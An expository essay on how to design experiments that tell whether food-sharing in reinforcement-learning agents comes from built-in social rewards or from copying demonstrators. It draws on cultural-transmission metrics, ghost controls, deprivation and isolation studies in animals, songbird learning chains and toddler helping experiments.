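An agent's cultural transmission (CT) score can be zero at the end of training even if the agent could not have learned without an expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw this in a small, empty world with four spheres, where training went through four phases.

At first the agent learned to move around and scored little. It then learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it began to remember the route after the bot had gone, and CT approached 1. Finally it learned to work out the order by trying spheres and seeing which ones gave a reward. It no longer needed the bot, so CT fell towards 0 while the agent's score continued to rise. It beat the bot, which wasted time by going through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

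Agents trained without an expert never learned the task, but by the end of training, the agent trained with one did equally well whether or not the expert was present. A researcher who tested only the finished agent might conclude that it had taught itself. Similarly, an agent that shares food whether or not others do may have started by copying sharers. A low final CT shows only that the agent no longer relies on demonstrators, so researchers need to measure CT throughout training.

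Researchers also need to be clear about what "solo" means. For Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind, A_solo is the score of an agent that trained with an expert and then took the test without one. Ye and colleagues used the same formula, but their A_solo came from separate agents that had never seen an expert. The first version measures how much an agent depends on an expert now, and the second measures how much experts contributed to its development. For DeepMind's finished agent, the first figure is close to 0, but the second would be about 1 or higher, because agents trained without an expert scored nothing.

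The no-demonstrator column of the factorial grid tests whether prosocial behaviour develops in an agent that never had demonstrators to copy. A complete experiment must also hide the demonstrators from an agent that grew up with them, to test whether its behaviour still depends on seeing them.

Agents don't always stop copying. When the DeepMind team made the worlds harder as the agent improved, CT stayed between about 0.75 and 0.85 and the agent never reached the final phase. So whether an agent still copies at the end of training can depend on whether it still has something to learn from others in the task.

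### Where reward alone can't produce copying

In some simulations, reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to copy. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes a short proof of this for tabular, fully observed settings. A tabular agent stores a separate value for every action in every situation, and in a fully observed setting it can see everything that affects its reward.

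Let x stand for the environment and y for what the expert is doing. If the expert's behaviour affects neither the agent's reward nor what happens next in the environment, the value of an action a depends only on x:

Q(x, y, a) = Q(x, a)

The best action then doesn't depend on what the expert does. The expert's behaviour could be a useful clue if some of x were hidden, but here the agent sees all of it. GoalCycle3D avoids the problem by hiding the order of the spheres and by using a neural network, which treats similar situations alike instead of storing each one separately.

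Many experiments on social drives use small grids in which the agent sees everything. If a tabular agent without social drives ignores its demonstrators in such a world, the setup guaranteed that result, so it isn't evidence about whether copying could explain sharing elsewhere. Drives would appear to explain all the prosocial behaviour only because the setup ruled out copying. Approval Reward changes this because the demonstrators' reactions then affect the agent's reward.

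A researcher can create an opportunity for copying by hiding from the agent something the demonstrators know, or by building in a tendency to copy. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) compared two built-in tendencies in agents searching a ten-by-ten grid for rewards. An expert accompanied the agents for the first 10 episodes and was absent for the last 10.

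One type, called decision biasing, mixes the agent's own policy with a rule for moving towards the expert:

π = (1 − ω) × π_own + ω × π_follow

A larger ω makes the agent follow the expert more. The other type, value shaping, adds a bonus κ to the agent's stored value for any action it sees the expert take. Keßler and colleagues tested both types in agents that planned with an internal map of the grid and in simpler agents that didn't, running 1,000 simulations per experiment.

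All the copying agents did better than the solitary ones while the expert was there. After it left, the simple agents with decision biasing did worse than simple agents that had always learned alone, because the copiers had relied on the expert and learned little about the rest of the grid. Planning agents with decision biasing kept improving and eventually did best, and agents with value shaping maintained their performance.

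If sharing stops when the demonstrators leave, the agents may have been copying in a way that has little lasting effect. But sharing that continues may also be copied, because an agent with value shaping could still have a high stored value for giving even though its reward function contains nothing about other agents. When Keßler and colleagues swapped the values of two rewards, these copied preferences could mislead the agents, although the planners recovered. Changing what the action achieves can therefore help to reveal a copied preference.

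### Ghost controls

An agent that watches a demonstrator learns at least what the demonstrator did and what happened as a result. Animal researchers separate the two with a ghost control, in which the subject sees the result but doesn't see anyone produce it.

In *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*, Hopper, Holmes and colleagues (2013) used a box whose door slid left or right to reveal a mealworm. They trained one monkey in each of two groups to push the door in a particular direction and let the others watch. Two-thirds of the 23 monkeys in these groups learned to open the box and favoured the direction they had seen.

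The researchers then tested monkeys that had never seen the box. In a group without a trained demonstrator, 54% opened it, so opening the door was weak evidence of copying, and the direction a monkey chose was much stronger evidence. Of the monkeys tested in pairs, 28% opened it. In the ghost control, the researchers moved the door with fishing line, and none of the eight monkeys opened it afterwards.

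These results don't show that the monkeys needed to see another monkey do it, because the ghost-control monkeys were alone while all the others had company. The results without a demonstrator suggest that company may have helped. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* raises the same problem with earlier ghost controls for chimpanzees and adds that a door moving by itself doesn't reveal anyone's goal. The only ape study it found with positive evidence of learning from a ghost display had another ape present.

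Other species and set-ups give different results. *The Ghosts in the Computer* reports that children as young as 17 months can learn from ghost displays. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reports that macaques learned from a computer's choices when those choices were clearly linked to the monkey's own reward. Failure in a ghost control may therefore mean that the display was hard to interpret.

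In a food-sharing simulation, the ghost version would show food moving from a store to a hungry partner, who then recovers. A bystander that neither gives nor takes food should be present so that the learner has company. The food should move at the same times and in the same amounts as with real demonstrators.

The ghost display can help explain a positive interaction in the factorial grid. If sympathetic agents only needed to learn how to help, the ghost display should increase their sharing too. If only real demonstrators increase it, copying or approval becomes a more likely explanation, although the agents may also have learned something from the demonstrators' movements that the ghost display left out.

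### Adapting the measure to helping

The original CT formula uses the agent's score, which doesn't work for helping. A selfish agent that copies sharers gives food away and loses reward, so its CT could be negative even if it copied them perfectly. Replacing each score with the fraction of opportunities at which the agent gives food to a hungry partner fixes this.

Suppose the demonstrators share food at 90% of opportunities. A learner shares at 70% when it can see them throughout, 60% when they disappear halfway, and 30% when it never sees them. Its CT for sharing is ½ × (0.70 − 0.30)/0.90 + ½ × (0.60 − 0.30)/0.90, or about 0.39. The hungry partner has to stay when the demonstrators disappear, because otherwise the learner has nobody to feed.

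When the learner is among hoarders, the researcher should count how often it keeps its spare food. Hoarders give so rarely that using their rate of giving would mean dividing by almost zero.

Ceiling effects also distort CT. If an agent already gives at 85% of opportunities without demonstrators, its CT would be only 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06, even if it perfectly matched sharers who give at 90%.

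A neutral habit solves this problem because the social drives don't affect it. For example, the demonstrators might open a box by touching five posts in a particular order. As in GoalCycle3D, 2 of the 24 possible cycles work, one the reverse of the other, and they change every episode so that agents still benefit from watching the demonstrators. The box should contain a small reward unrelated to hunger, so that agents without demonstrators don't go hungry because they open it less often.

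Half the sharer groups and half the hoarder groups should demonstrate one direction, and the remaining groups the other. If m is the fraction of the learner's successful openings that match the direction it saw, 2m − 1 measures copying on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A learner that matches 95% of the time scores 0.9.

If an agent copies hoarders' habit of going round the posts a certain way but keeps sharing, its sharing has persisted even though it could learn from them. We learn very little if it copies neither the habit nor the hoarding. If it ignores the habit but shares more among sharers, general copying is a poor explanation. Approval is a better one, provided that the demonstrators care about sharing but not about which way anyone goes round the posts.

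The neutral habit doesn't show whether a learner saw its demonstrators give or keep food. The learner might meet them at the posts every day but be elsewhere whenever they feed a partner or bury their spare food. Researchers should record how often each learner has a demonstrator in view when that demonstrator gives or keeps food.

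## Raising agents without demonstrators

The agents in the no-demonstrator column of the grid must grow up without seeing anyone help, while still having every opportunity to help and to learn how.

### The procedure

The researcher first removes anything that shows helping to the learner. This includes experts, scripted helpers and recordings of them, such as stored episodes that the training program replays. The researcher keeps the partner, which should get hungry, show its hunger and recover when it eats, because otherwise a drive like Sympathy Reward has nothing to respond to. The partner shouldn't be able to give food away, since naive agents that can help each other may start a tradition of helping by demonstrating it to each other.

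Each agent should start from its own random weights, because weights from earlier training can carry over habits learned during that training, as they do in a language model.

Without demonstrators, an agent has to discover helping by accident. In one task described below, it must pick up food, carry it four squares and hand it over. An agent that starts beside the food and chooses at random among five actions has a 1 in 15,625 (5⁶) chance of making those six moves in a row. A million steps of practice were enough for that task, but in a richer world an agent might never discover how to help, and its drive would go unused. One remedy is to reward agents in every arm, early in training, for carrying food to an empty bin. This teaches them to deliver food without letting them see anyone receive help.

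The researcher tests the trained agent twice, each time with a hungry partner it has never met. In the first test, the researcher freezes the agent's weights so that reward can't change it. This measures the habits that the drive has left behind. In the second, the agent continues to learn from its reward, which shows whether the reward still supports those habits. Similarly, the psychologist William James held in 1890 that most instincts exist to give rise to habits and then fade away, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

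| Learning off | Learning on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Keeps helping | The agent's reward still supports the habit |
| Helps | Stops helping | The habit formed earlier, and nothing rewards it now |
| Doesn't help | Starts helping | The reward supports helping, but the agent hadn't discovered it |
| Doesn't help | Still doesn't help | The drive is missing, too weak, or blind to the partner's need |

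An agent with a memory can still learn a little while its weights are frozen. DeepMind's agents used their memory to learn a new route within a single episode. Researchers should therefore clear the agent's memory before each trial and count its first opportunity to help separately from later ones.

### Yoshida and Man's three tasks

Yoshida and Man based their work on experiments with capuchin monkeys. When a mesh separated two monkeys and only one could reach the food, that monkey would share it. The simplest of Yoshida and Man's three tasks is the one described earlier, in which an agent with food (the "possessor") either eats it or passes it to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats.

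Yoshida and Man use D for an agent's distance from a healthy state, and the possessor earns reward when D falls:

r = β × (D_t − D_t+1)

Here β is a scaling constant. They call D itself a drive, but it measures need, and a hungry agent has a high D whether or not it cares about anyone else. In this task, D is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The social drive consists of adding the partner's need to the possessor's own:

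D = D_possessor + w × D_partner, with w = 0.5

When the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, passing food with w = 0.5 lowers D by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47. Passing also leaves the possessor with a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which eating would have prevented, and this risk raises D by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29 on average. Counting only the next step, passing is therefore better than eating whenever w is above 0.1. But the agents learn to maximise reward over many steps, so a weaker drive could be enough, because a possessor whose energy drops can eat at the next step, while the partner stays fed for about ten steps on average.

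The four conditions combine two features, seeing the partner's need and being rewarded for relieving it.

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's need counts in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

A run could last up to 2,000 steps if both agents stayed alive. With training, runs became long in the affective and full conditions but stayed short in the other two.

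The second task takes place in a corridor of five squares, with food at the right end and the partner trapped at the left. Energy now varies continuously, falling by 0.003 per step and rising by 0.1 with each meal. The run ends if either agent's energy moves more than 1 unit from its ideal level of 0. Each agent needs a meal about every 33 steps, and the possessor can deliver a meal and return in 10 steps, so it can keep both agents alive without going hungry itself.

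In the third task, both agents can move around an open field, gather food and feed each other. At each step, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move. It then has about 300 steps to live unless the other brings food. Agents rewarded for relieving their partner's need learned to help, but those in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions didn't, even though a selfish agent might gain from keeping a potential rescuer alive. This task is a less clean test without demonstrators, because the two agents shared one network, pooled their experience and could receive help from each other.

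### Reading a partner's hunger without a teacher

In those experiments, the simulator gave the possessor direct access to the partner's energy level. It did the same in an earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). The later version also includes agents that have to infer the partner's energy level from its outward expression, a set of five numbers. A fixed network, identical in both agents, computes these numbers from the energy level.

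The possessor observes both its own energy and its own expression. It uses these pairs to train a second network, the self-decoder, to estimate energy from expression, so it needs no outside labels for what hunger looks like. It then applies the self-decoder to its partner's expression and adds the estimated need to its own.

Yoshida and Man tested this in the corridor, with and without training the decoder. In the cognitive and full conditions, they also compared agents that observed the partner's raw expression with agents that observed the decoded estimate. The figures are the average number of steps both agents survived, with 95% margins.

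| Decoder and observation | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Trained, decoded estimate | 342 ± 36 | (no observation) | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained, raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained, decoded estimate | 295 ± 26 | (no observation) | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at its ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the cognitive agents barely helped their partners. With the social drive and a trained decoder, pairs survived six to eight times as long.

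The unexplained gain with an untrained decoder didn't appear in the simplest task, and Yoshida and Man suspect it is related to energy being continuous in the corridor. The results also varied widely between runs. With 20 runs per condition, a margin of 802 implies a standard deviation of about 1,700, well above the average of 1,125. Some runs probably went very well while many others went little better than runs without a social drive. If so, an untrained decoder may work when its random weights happen to give a usable reading of hunger.

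Agents learned to relieve a partner's hunger when the designers had put that hunger into their reward, which isn't very surprising. The cognitive agents' failure is more informative, because they could see exactly when their partner was starving and had all the skills needed to help.

### Social behaviour without a social drive

Yoshida and Man's results would mean much less without the agents that had no social drive, because agents can develop social behaviour even when their reward has nothing to do with others. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) raised eight artificial fish in virtual tanks, four orange ones together and four blue ones together. Each fish had its own neural network and saw through a small camera on its head. Its only reward was for curiosity. Part of its network predicted what it would see next, and the reward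 was larger when the prediction was further off.

After a million steps of training, the researchers froze the weights and tested each fish 1,000 times between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the colour they had grown up with, compared with 50% by chance. Five had a strong preference, but the other three spent only 55% to 63% of their time near the familiar colour, even though all eight had the same learning algorithm and equivalent surroundings.

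A fish that seeks surprises learns to follow other fish, because they are the least predictable things in a plain white tank. When learning stops, the habit remains, and the fish stays loyal to its own group. McGraw and colleagues expect that this preference would probably not develop if learning never stopped, because the fish would keep looking for new surprises. If they are right, the attachment would be stable in a test with learning off but would gradually fade in a test with learning on.

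*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) reports further experiments by the same team. Fish that grew up alone showed little or no preference for their own colour. Cutting the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength also weakened the preference. The fish needed both curiosity and company to develop a strong preference, and no social drive was involved.

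The company an agent grows up with can even be an inanimate object. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) trained curious agents with bodies modelled on newborn birds. They measured grouping with an index that is about 1 when agents are scattered at random and approaches 0 when they cluster. Agents raised together scored 0.40, and agents raised alone scored 1.19. In another experiment, each agent grew up alone with one moving object. It later spent more time near that object than near one of a different colour or shape, much like the goslings that followed boots.

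Curiosity could lead an agent to help others as well as to swim with a shoal. A hungry partner's expression changes when it gets food, and a curious agent might feed it just to see the change. If a designer also gave this agent Sympathy Reward and tested no agents without it, the feeding would look like proof that Sympathy Reward worked. The designer therefore needs to test knockout agents, which lack Sympathy Reward but keep their curiosity.

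### The dispute over deprivation experiments

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace defined instinct as the ability to perform a complex act "without teaching or experience" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An agent raised without demonstrators gets no teaching but still has plenty of experience. Biologists and psychologists argued for decades over how much this matters.

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, defended deprivation experiments in 1965. Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, discusses Lorenz's example of a stickleback that grows up without seeing a rival's red belly. Lorenz concluded that if the fish attacks the first red-bellied rival it meets, it has inborn information about rivals. If it doesn't attack, he thought we couldn't conclude that the behaviour is normally learned, because the experimenter may have withheld something the fish needs to develop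 properly or left out the situation that triggers an attack.

An agent that fails to feed its partner raises the same doubts. It may lack a basic skill such as carrying food, or the partner may show its hunger in a way the agent can't detect. Training with the empty bin deals with the first problem. For the second, the researcher can check whether the agent's network distinguishes a hungry partner from a well-fed one.

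Lorenz also thought that positive results could mislead. A stickleback might be born responding to red and learn very quickly, during the first test, that the red should be underneath. Researchers can rule this out in a simulation by freezing the agent's weights and clearing its memory, which isn't possible with a real stickleback.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman had published a more basic objection in 1953. An animal raised in isolation still has its own body, movements and physical surroundings, and any of these may contribute to behaviour that looks unlearned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehrman argued that internal and external influences interact in so many ways during development that Lorenz's sharp line between instinctive and acquired behaviour was untenable. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* notes that Lorenz never gave up the distinction.

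Gilbert Gottlieb's work on mallard ducklings shows how easily an experimenter can overlook such an influence. A mallard mother leads her brood from the nest with a particular call, and newly hatched ducklings strongly prefer it to the calls of other species. They prefer it even if their eggs were kept in isolation, so by the usual test the preference is innate. But ducklings start making sounds before they hatch, and Gottlieb wondered whether hearing themselves made a difference. *Developmental and dynamic systems* (2026) reports that when he prevented them from making any sound, the preference for the mother's call disappeared. Muted ducklings that heard a chicken's call before hatching later preferred the chicken's call. *Development of Communication Behaviour* (2012) treats this as a case in which an animal's normal response to a signal depends on experience it produces itself.

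Yoshida and Man's agents resemble these ducklings because they learn to read a partner's expression by observing their own, which they can still do when isolated from other agents. Leaving the decoder untrained is equivalent to muting the duckling, and in the full condition it cut joint survival by more than half. A researcher could also copy the chicken experiment by training the decoder on false pairs, so that it reads the expression of a full stomach as hunger. If the agent then feeds its partner at the wrong times, its drive is intact but it has learned the wrong expression for hunger.

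Lorenz responded to cases of learning before birth by proposing, half in jest, an "innate schoolmarm", an inborn mechanism that teaches the animal what it needs to know. A reward function plays a similar role. Sympathy Reward contains no instructions for carrying food along a corridor, but an agent that has it can learn to do so.

Senchuk wasn't satisfied with this answer. He imagined a chick that learns inside the egg to peck at red spots on the shell, which prepares it to peck at red seeds. But the spots appear only when the temperature outside is right, so it is unclear whether the learning comes from an inborn teaching mechanism or from the weather. The result of a deprivation experiment also depends on when the deprivation starts. If an experimenter removes the spots, the chick never learns to peck at small red things. If the experimenter leaves the spots alone and withholds red seeds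 until after hatching, the chick pecks at them immediately and the behaviour looks innate.

We know what an artificial agent's built-in drive is because the designer wrote it. Whether the resulting behaviour should be called innate is as unclear as it is for the chick, so we test whether a particular drive affects the behaviour.

Even that claim applies only to a given upbringing. Senchuk quotes the psychologist Kurt Koffka, who compared behaviour to an electric current. The current depends on both the voltage and the conductivity of the circuit, and it makes no sense to ask how much of it comes from each. We can still ask how much the current falls when we lower the voltage, but the answer depends on the conductivity. In the same way, the effect of removing a drive depends on the agent's companions.

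### Lack of teachers and lack of company

An experimenter who takes away all other agents removes more than demonstrations. In the early 1960s the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues began raising infant monkeys in two kinds of isolation, which *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* (2017) describes. In total isolation, the infant couldn't see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. In partial isolation it could do everything except touch. If a monkey from total isolation later ignored a companion in distress, we couldn't tell whether it had needed someone to show it what to do or had simply needed company. (The review adds that ethical rules would most likely forbid the most extreme of these experiments now.)

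Harlow's best-known experiment suggests how much company can matter even when there is no behaviour to copy. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* (2022) explains that he took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers the day after birth and gave each two artificial mothers, one made mostly of wire that provided food and one covered in terry cloth that didn't. The infants spent far more time with the cloth mother.

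Infants raised only with others of their own age have company but no adults to copy, but they also miss out on maternal care. *Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* (2023) compared 14 monkeys raised this way with 11 that lived with their mothers in groups containing several adults. The peer-raised monkeys showed abnormal anxiety, but the comparison can't separate the effect of having no adults to copy from the effect of losing maternal care.

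A simulation can separate these causes because the researcher can supply food and safety without a mother. One group of agents grows up alone, another with the neutral companions described earlier, which never face a choice about sharing, and a third with helpers. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of company, and comparing the last two shows the effect of demonstrators. The grid's no-demonstrator column already has neutral companions, so the solitary group is an addition to the grid. The solitary agents must still meet a hungry partner in the test, and their first reaction may reflect the novelty of having a partner.

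The age at testing also matters. *Oxytocin receptors influence the development and maintenance of social behavior in zebrafish* (2022) describes real fish that grew up alone from two days after fertilisation. They first developed a preference for other fish at about the same pace as fish raised with company, but by eight weeks they no longer showed a significant preference. A researcher who tested them only at four weeks might have called the preference innate, while one who tested them only at eight weeks might have concluded that fish learn it from company. The artificial fish that grew up alone showed little or no preference at the end of training, so curiosity can't fully explain the preference in real fish.

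The remedy is to test at several ages. In one experiment, McGraw and colleagues saved the weights of their artificial fish at 20 evenly spaced points so they could test the same individuals at each age. Researchers studying food sharing can do the same, and the tests won't affect the agents' later development because they run on saved copies.

### Showing feelings without showing help

Byrnes's ideas for building social drives into an AI are hard to combine with this procedure. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three requirements. The AI must have concepts of human emotions that the rest of its program can identify, it must use those concepts when it thinks about people, and those thoughts must trigger the social rewards.

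Byrnes considers several ways to give an AI concepts of emotions. The AI could have human-like emotions and learn to recognise them in others. Programmers could write the concepts by hand, but he doubts this makes sense, because the hard part is relating each emotion to all the sights, sounds and situations that go with it. Or the AI could watch people for a long time, on YouTube for example, and form its own concepts, which the programmers would then find and label. He leans towards this last approach, with some reservations.

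An AI that has watched YouTube has seen many people help each other, so if it turns out to be kind, either the drive or the videos could be responsible. But removing the videos could also disable the drive, because without them the AI may never form the concept of distress that Sympathy Reward depends on.

The researcher can remove acts of helping from what the AI sees and keep displays of feeling. The AI might watch someone stub a toe and wince, or a hungry person sit down to a meal. It needs to see relief as well as distress. If every video stopped just before the helper arrived, the AI might conclude that distress never ends. It's better to show people who recover by themselves or get lucky, such as a lost hiker who finds the path again. The researcher also has to remove stories and comments that praise kindness, as well as cruelty and refusals to help, which the AI could also copy.

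This is much easier in a food-sharing simulation. One group of learners watches other agents get hungry, find food and recover, without seeing any agent give another anything. A matched group sees the same amount of hunger and relief, but another agent brings the food. Before comparing how often the two groups help, the researcher should check that they recognise hunger equally well. If they do, and the second group helps more, the extra helping comes from having watched help, not from being better at recognising hunger.

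Byrnes thinks that watching videos can lead to Sympathy Reward, but that Approval Reward requires people to react to the AI itself. He tentatively suggests ordinary conversation, in which a person asks the AI to solve a problem and says "great!" when it does. In a test without demonstrators, this would teach the AI that solving people's problems wins approval. The person could instead praise something that benefits nobody, such as stacking blocks in a certain order, so that the AI learns what approval looks like without learning that helping earns it.

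Yoshida and Man's self-decoder could replace the videos. It is a small-scale version of Byrnes's first option, because the agent learns what hunger looks like from its own hunger. This works only if the agent sometimes gets hungry. If a researcher keeps it well fed throughout its upbringing, the decoder will have no examples of serious need, and the agent may misread a starving partner.

The decoder also relies on both agents expressing hunger in the same way. An AI that observed its own low battery would learn very little from it about why a person was crying. To test how much this matters, a researcher could gradually change the partner's expression network until it no longer resembles the learner's. The point at which the learner stops feeding its partner at the right times would show how similar two agents must be for one to understand the other without a teacher.

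## Finding hidden demonstrators

Even after a researcher removes the scripted helpers from a simulation, the learner may still have examples to copy. Other agents learning alongside it can provide them, and so can a bot that trains it in basic skills. An agent built on a language model has already been trained on text about helping before the experiment begins. If the researcher overlooks one of these sources, helping that the agent learned from it will look like the result of a built-in drive.

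### Peers

Suppose four naive agents train together near a hungry partner. One delivers food by accident, the others see this and copy it, and by the end of training all four share. The first agent was a demonstrator for the other three, even though none of the four was an expert.

Peers can also affect each other without copying. In *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating*, Messer, Burgess and colleagues (2017) paired children of about six and let each child choose whether a partner got one reward or two. Neither choice reduced the chooser's own reward. Children gave more after an initially selfish partner became more generous, which the researchers interpret as a calculated form of reciprocity. An agent could do the same without any social drive if it had learned that favours are returned.

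Songbirds show how much untaught animals can develop together. A young male zebra finch normally learns his song by copying adult males. If he hears none while growing up, he sings an "isolate song" with drawn-out or stuttered notes and an irregular rhythm. A deprivation experiment would therefore suggest that normal song isn't innate. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) asked what would happen if such birds founded their own colony.

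The experimenters removed the fathers seven days after the chicks hatched and left the chicks with their mothers, who don't sing. From day 30 to at least day 120, each young male lived alone in a soundproof box. Six of these males became tutors, and 13 unrelated young males each spent 90 days alone with one of them.

The pupils typically copied all of their tutor's syllables but changed the unusual ones. They kept the length of syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds and shortened longer ones. One syllable lasted 367 milliseconds in a tutor's song and 243 in his pupil's. If a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupil reduced it to between 20% and 30% of his own song. Ten of the 13 pupils sang more like normal birds than their tutors did on all three timescales the researchers measured.

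Some of the pupils then became tutors, and the lines continued for two to five generations. On a scale summarising the sound's fine structure, isolates averaged 1.3, their pupils 0.3 and later generations 0.03, compared with −0.4 for normal birds. The eight birds from later generations didn't differ significantly from normal ones on this scale. Rhythm scores changed more slowly, from 4.1 to 2.2 and then 1.4, still well above the normal −2.

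Fehér and colleagues also put one isolate male and three unrelated females in a soundproof chamber to breed. Over two years and five generations of learners, the colony's song also moved towards normal song, especially in rhythm. The researchers judged this result only qualitatively because they had a single colony. Nearly all the learners were related to the founder, whereas the one-to-one lines used unrelated birds to separate the effects of inheritance and teaching.

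Young males in the colony copied syllables from their siblings and included the females' long calls in their songs, even though females don't sing. Similarly, a simulated companion that never shares food could demonstrate part of the sharing behaviour, for instance by carrying food past the learner.

A researcher can detect this kind of teaching by comparing cohorts. Suppose the sharing rates of agents within a cohort have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the agents don't influence each other, the averages of four-agent cohorts should have a standard deviation of about 20/√4 = 10 points. A much larger spread means that agents resemble the others in their cohort. If every cohort lived in the same set of worlds, the agents probably influenced each other.

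This comparison misses a tradition that arises in every cohort, so some agents should grow up as the only learner in their world, with the usual neutral companions. The box with five posts, described earlier, can also show whether the members of a cohort copy each other. Agents that have never seen anyone open it should be equally likely to go round the posts in either direction, so if the members of a cohort keep choosing the same direction as each other, they are copying.

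Simulated agents can learn from each other without meeting. If they share one network or pool their experience, as in Yoshida and Man's open-field task, what one agent discovers by chance changes how all of them behave. Giving each agent its own network and its own store of experience prevents this.

### Chains of learners

Researchers can also use peer learning as a test. They raise the first agent without demonstrators, freeze its weights, and make it the only demonstrator for a new agent that starts from random weights. The second agent then teaches a third, and the chain continues in the same way. Only behaviour passes from one generation to the next. Researchers measure each agent's sharing after its teacher has gone and count the whole chain as one independent observation.

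Fehér and colleagues describe their chains with an equation that, for averages, reduces to:

P(n + 1) = a + c × P(n)

Here P(n) is the behaviour of generation n. The number c measures how closely pupils follow their tutors, and a is what pupils contribute whoever teaches them. If c is between 0 and 1, the chain settles at a/(1 − c) wherever it starts. With a = 0.35 and c = 0.5, for example, sharing settles at 70%:

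| Generation | Chain started by an untaught agent | Chain started by a scripted agent that always shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 45% | 85% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 63.8% | 73.8% |
| Settles at | 70% | 70% |

If c is 1 and a is 0, pupils copy faithfully apart from random errors, and the behaviour drifts without settling. A chain with c only slightly below 1 settles so slowly that a short experiment could miss it. Fehér and colleagues estimated c at 0.86 by comparing pupils' sounds with their tutors'. At that value, four rounds of teaching would close only about 45% of the gap to normal song. The finches closed more than half of it in the first round, so a straight line describes their learning only roughly.

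When chains with different starting points converge, the learners must be changing what they copy in a consistent direction. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages*, a review of such experiments, concludes that songbirds and people begin learning with at least some implicit expectations. Fehér and colleagues compare their finches to deaf children in Managua, Nicaragua, who spontaneously developed a sign language.

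But an expectation about what to copy isn't a social drive. The finches may have shortened long syllables because short ones are easier to remember or sing. In a food-sharing world, pupils might learn sharing more readily than hoarding because a handover is easier to notice than a decision to keep food. Or sharing may benefit the sharer, in which case selfish agents will also get better at it with each generation.

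The researcher can separate these explanations by running the same chains with knockouts. Suppose chains with the full specification settle at 70% sharing. If chains without social drives settle at 60%, most of the sharing comes from something other than the drives. If they settle at 5%, the drives cause most of it. Chains with a sham drive would show whether the extra reward alone could cause the difference.

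A chain can also reveal a drive that a test on one generation would miss. In the table, the untaught agent shares only 20% of the time, so a designer might discard its specification as too weak. But agents with the same specification reach 64% by the fourth generation, because each generation builds on what the last one discovered. The finches' normal song likewise returned over several generations of learning, without needing any genetic change.

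### Warm-up games

An influential 2006 experiment found that 18-month-olds would help an adult unprompted, which many psychologists took as a sign of inborn altruism. The experimenters had first played with the children for a few minutes to put them at ease, according to Medical Xpress' *Altruistic behavior may be governed more by relationships than instincts, psychologist finds* (2014). The Stanford psychologists Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck suspected that this play had affected the results.

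Researchers divided 34 one- and two-year-olds into two groups. In one group, the experimenter and child chatted while rolling a ball back and forth. In the other, they chatted just as much but played side by side, each with their own ball. A few minutes later, the experimenter knocked an object off the table, pretending it was an accident. Children who had shared a ball were three times as likely to help pick it up. In a slightly different version with older children, those who had shared a ball were twice as likely to help.

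The study was small, and the result doesn't show that toddlers have no drive to help. Nobody in either group demonstrated picking things up for someone else. Dweck and Barragan think the game made the children trust the experimenter. In Byrnes's terms, it may have turned a stranger into someone the child liked, who could then trigger Sympathy Reward. The game could have activated an inborn drive, or it could have taught the children that people in that setting do things for each other.

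One way to separate these possibilities is to test whether the extra help extends to someone who wasn't part of the game. *Toddlers prefer to help familiar people* (2018) reports a related experiment in which toddlers helped an adult reach a clothespin more often if they had already got to know that adult. Getting to know one adult did not make them more helpful to a stranger, although earlier work had found that familiarity with one person made children more helpful to others. The newer result fits a drive that depends on who needs help better than it fits a general lesson about helping.

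Children will also give when the adult gives nothing back. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, an adult begged for fruit and kept whatever the infants handed over. Of the 23 infants who gave the begging adult any fruit, 10 did so on every trial. The infants therefore didn't need to receive anything in return during the test, but they may already have learned about giving and receiving at home. The researchers also timed how long the adult held the fruit, to check that it was similar in the control group, where the adult didn't beg.

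In a simulation, the equivalent of the friendly experimenter is a scripted bot that trains agents in basic skills. The obvious way to teach agents to pass objects before the main experiment is to have a bot pass a block to the learner and reward the learner for passing it back. By the time the learner meets a hungry partner, it has seen hundreds of handovers and been rewarded for its own. It may then pass food to the partner out of habit, even if it has no social drives.

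To test whether a passing game teaches agents to share, the designer can give each agent one of two warm-ups. In one, the agent and a bot pass a block back and forth. In the other, each moves its own block into a bin, with the same number of movements and the same reward. Every agent then meets two hungry partners, one that looks and moves like the bot and one that doesn't. If agents without social drives share more after the passing game, the game taught them a habit. If the game changes only how agents with Sympathy Reward treat the partner that resembles the bot, it probably affected whom they care about.

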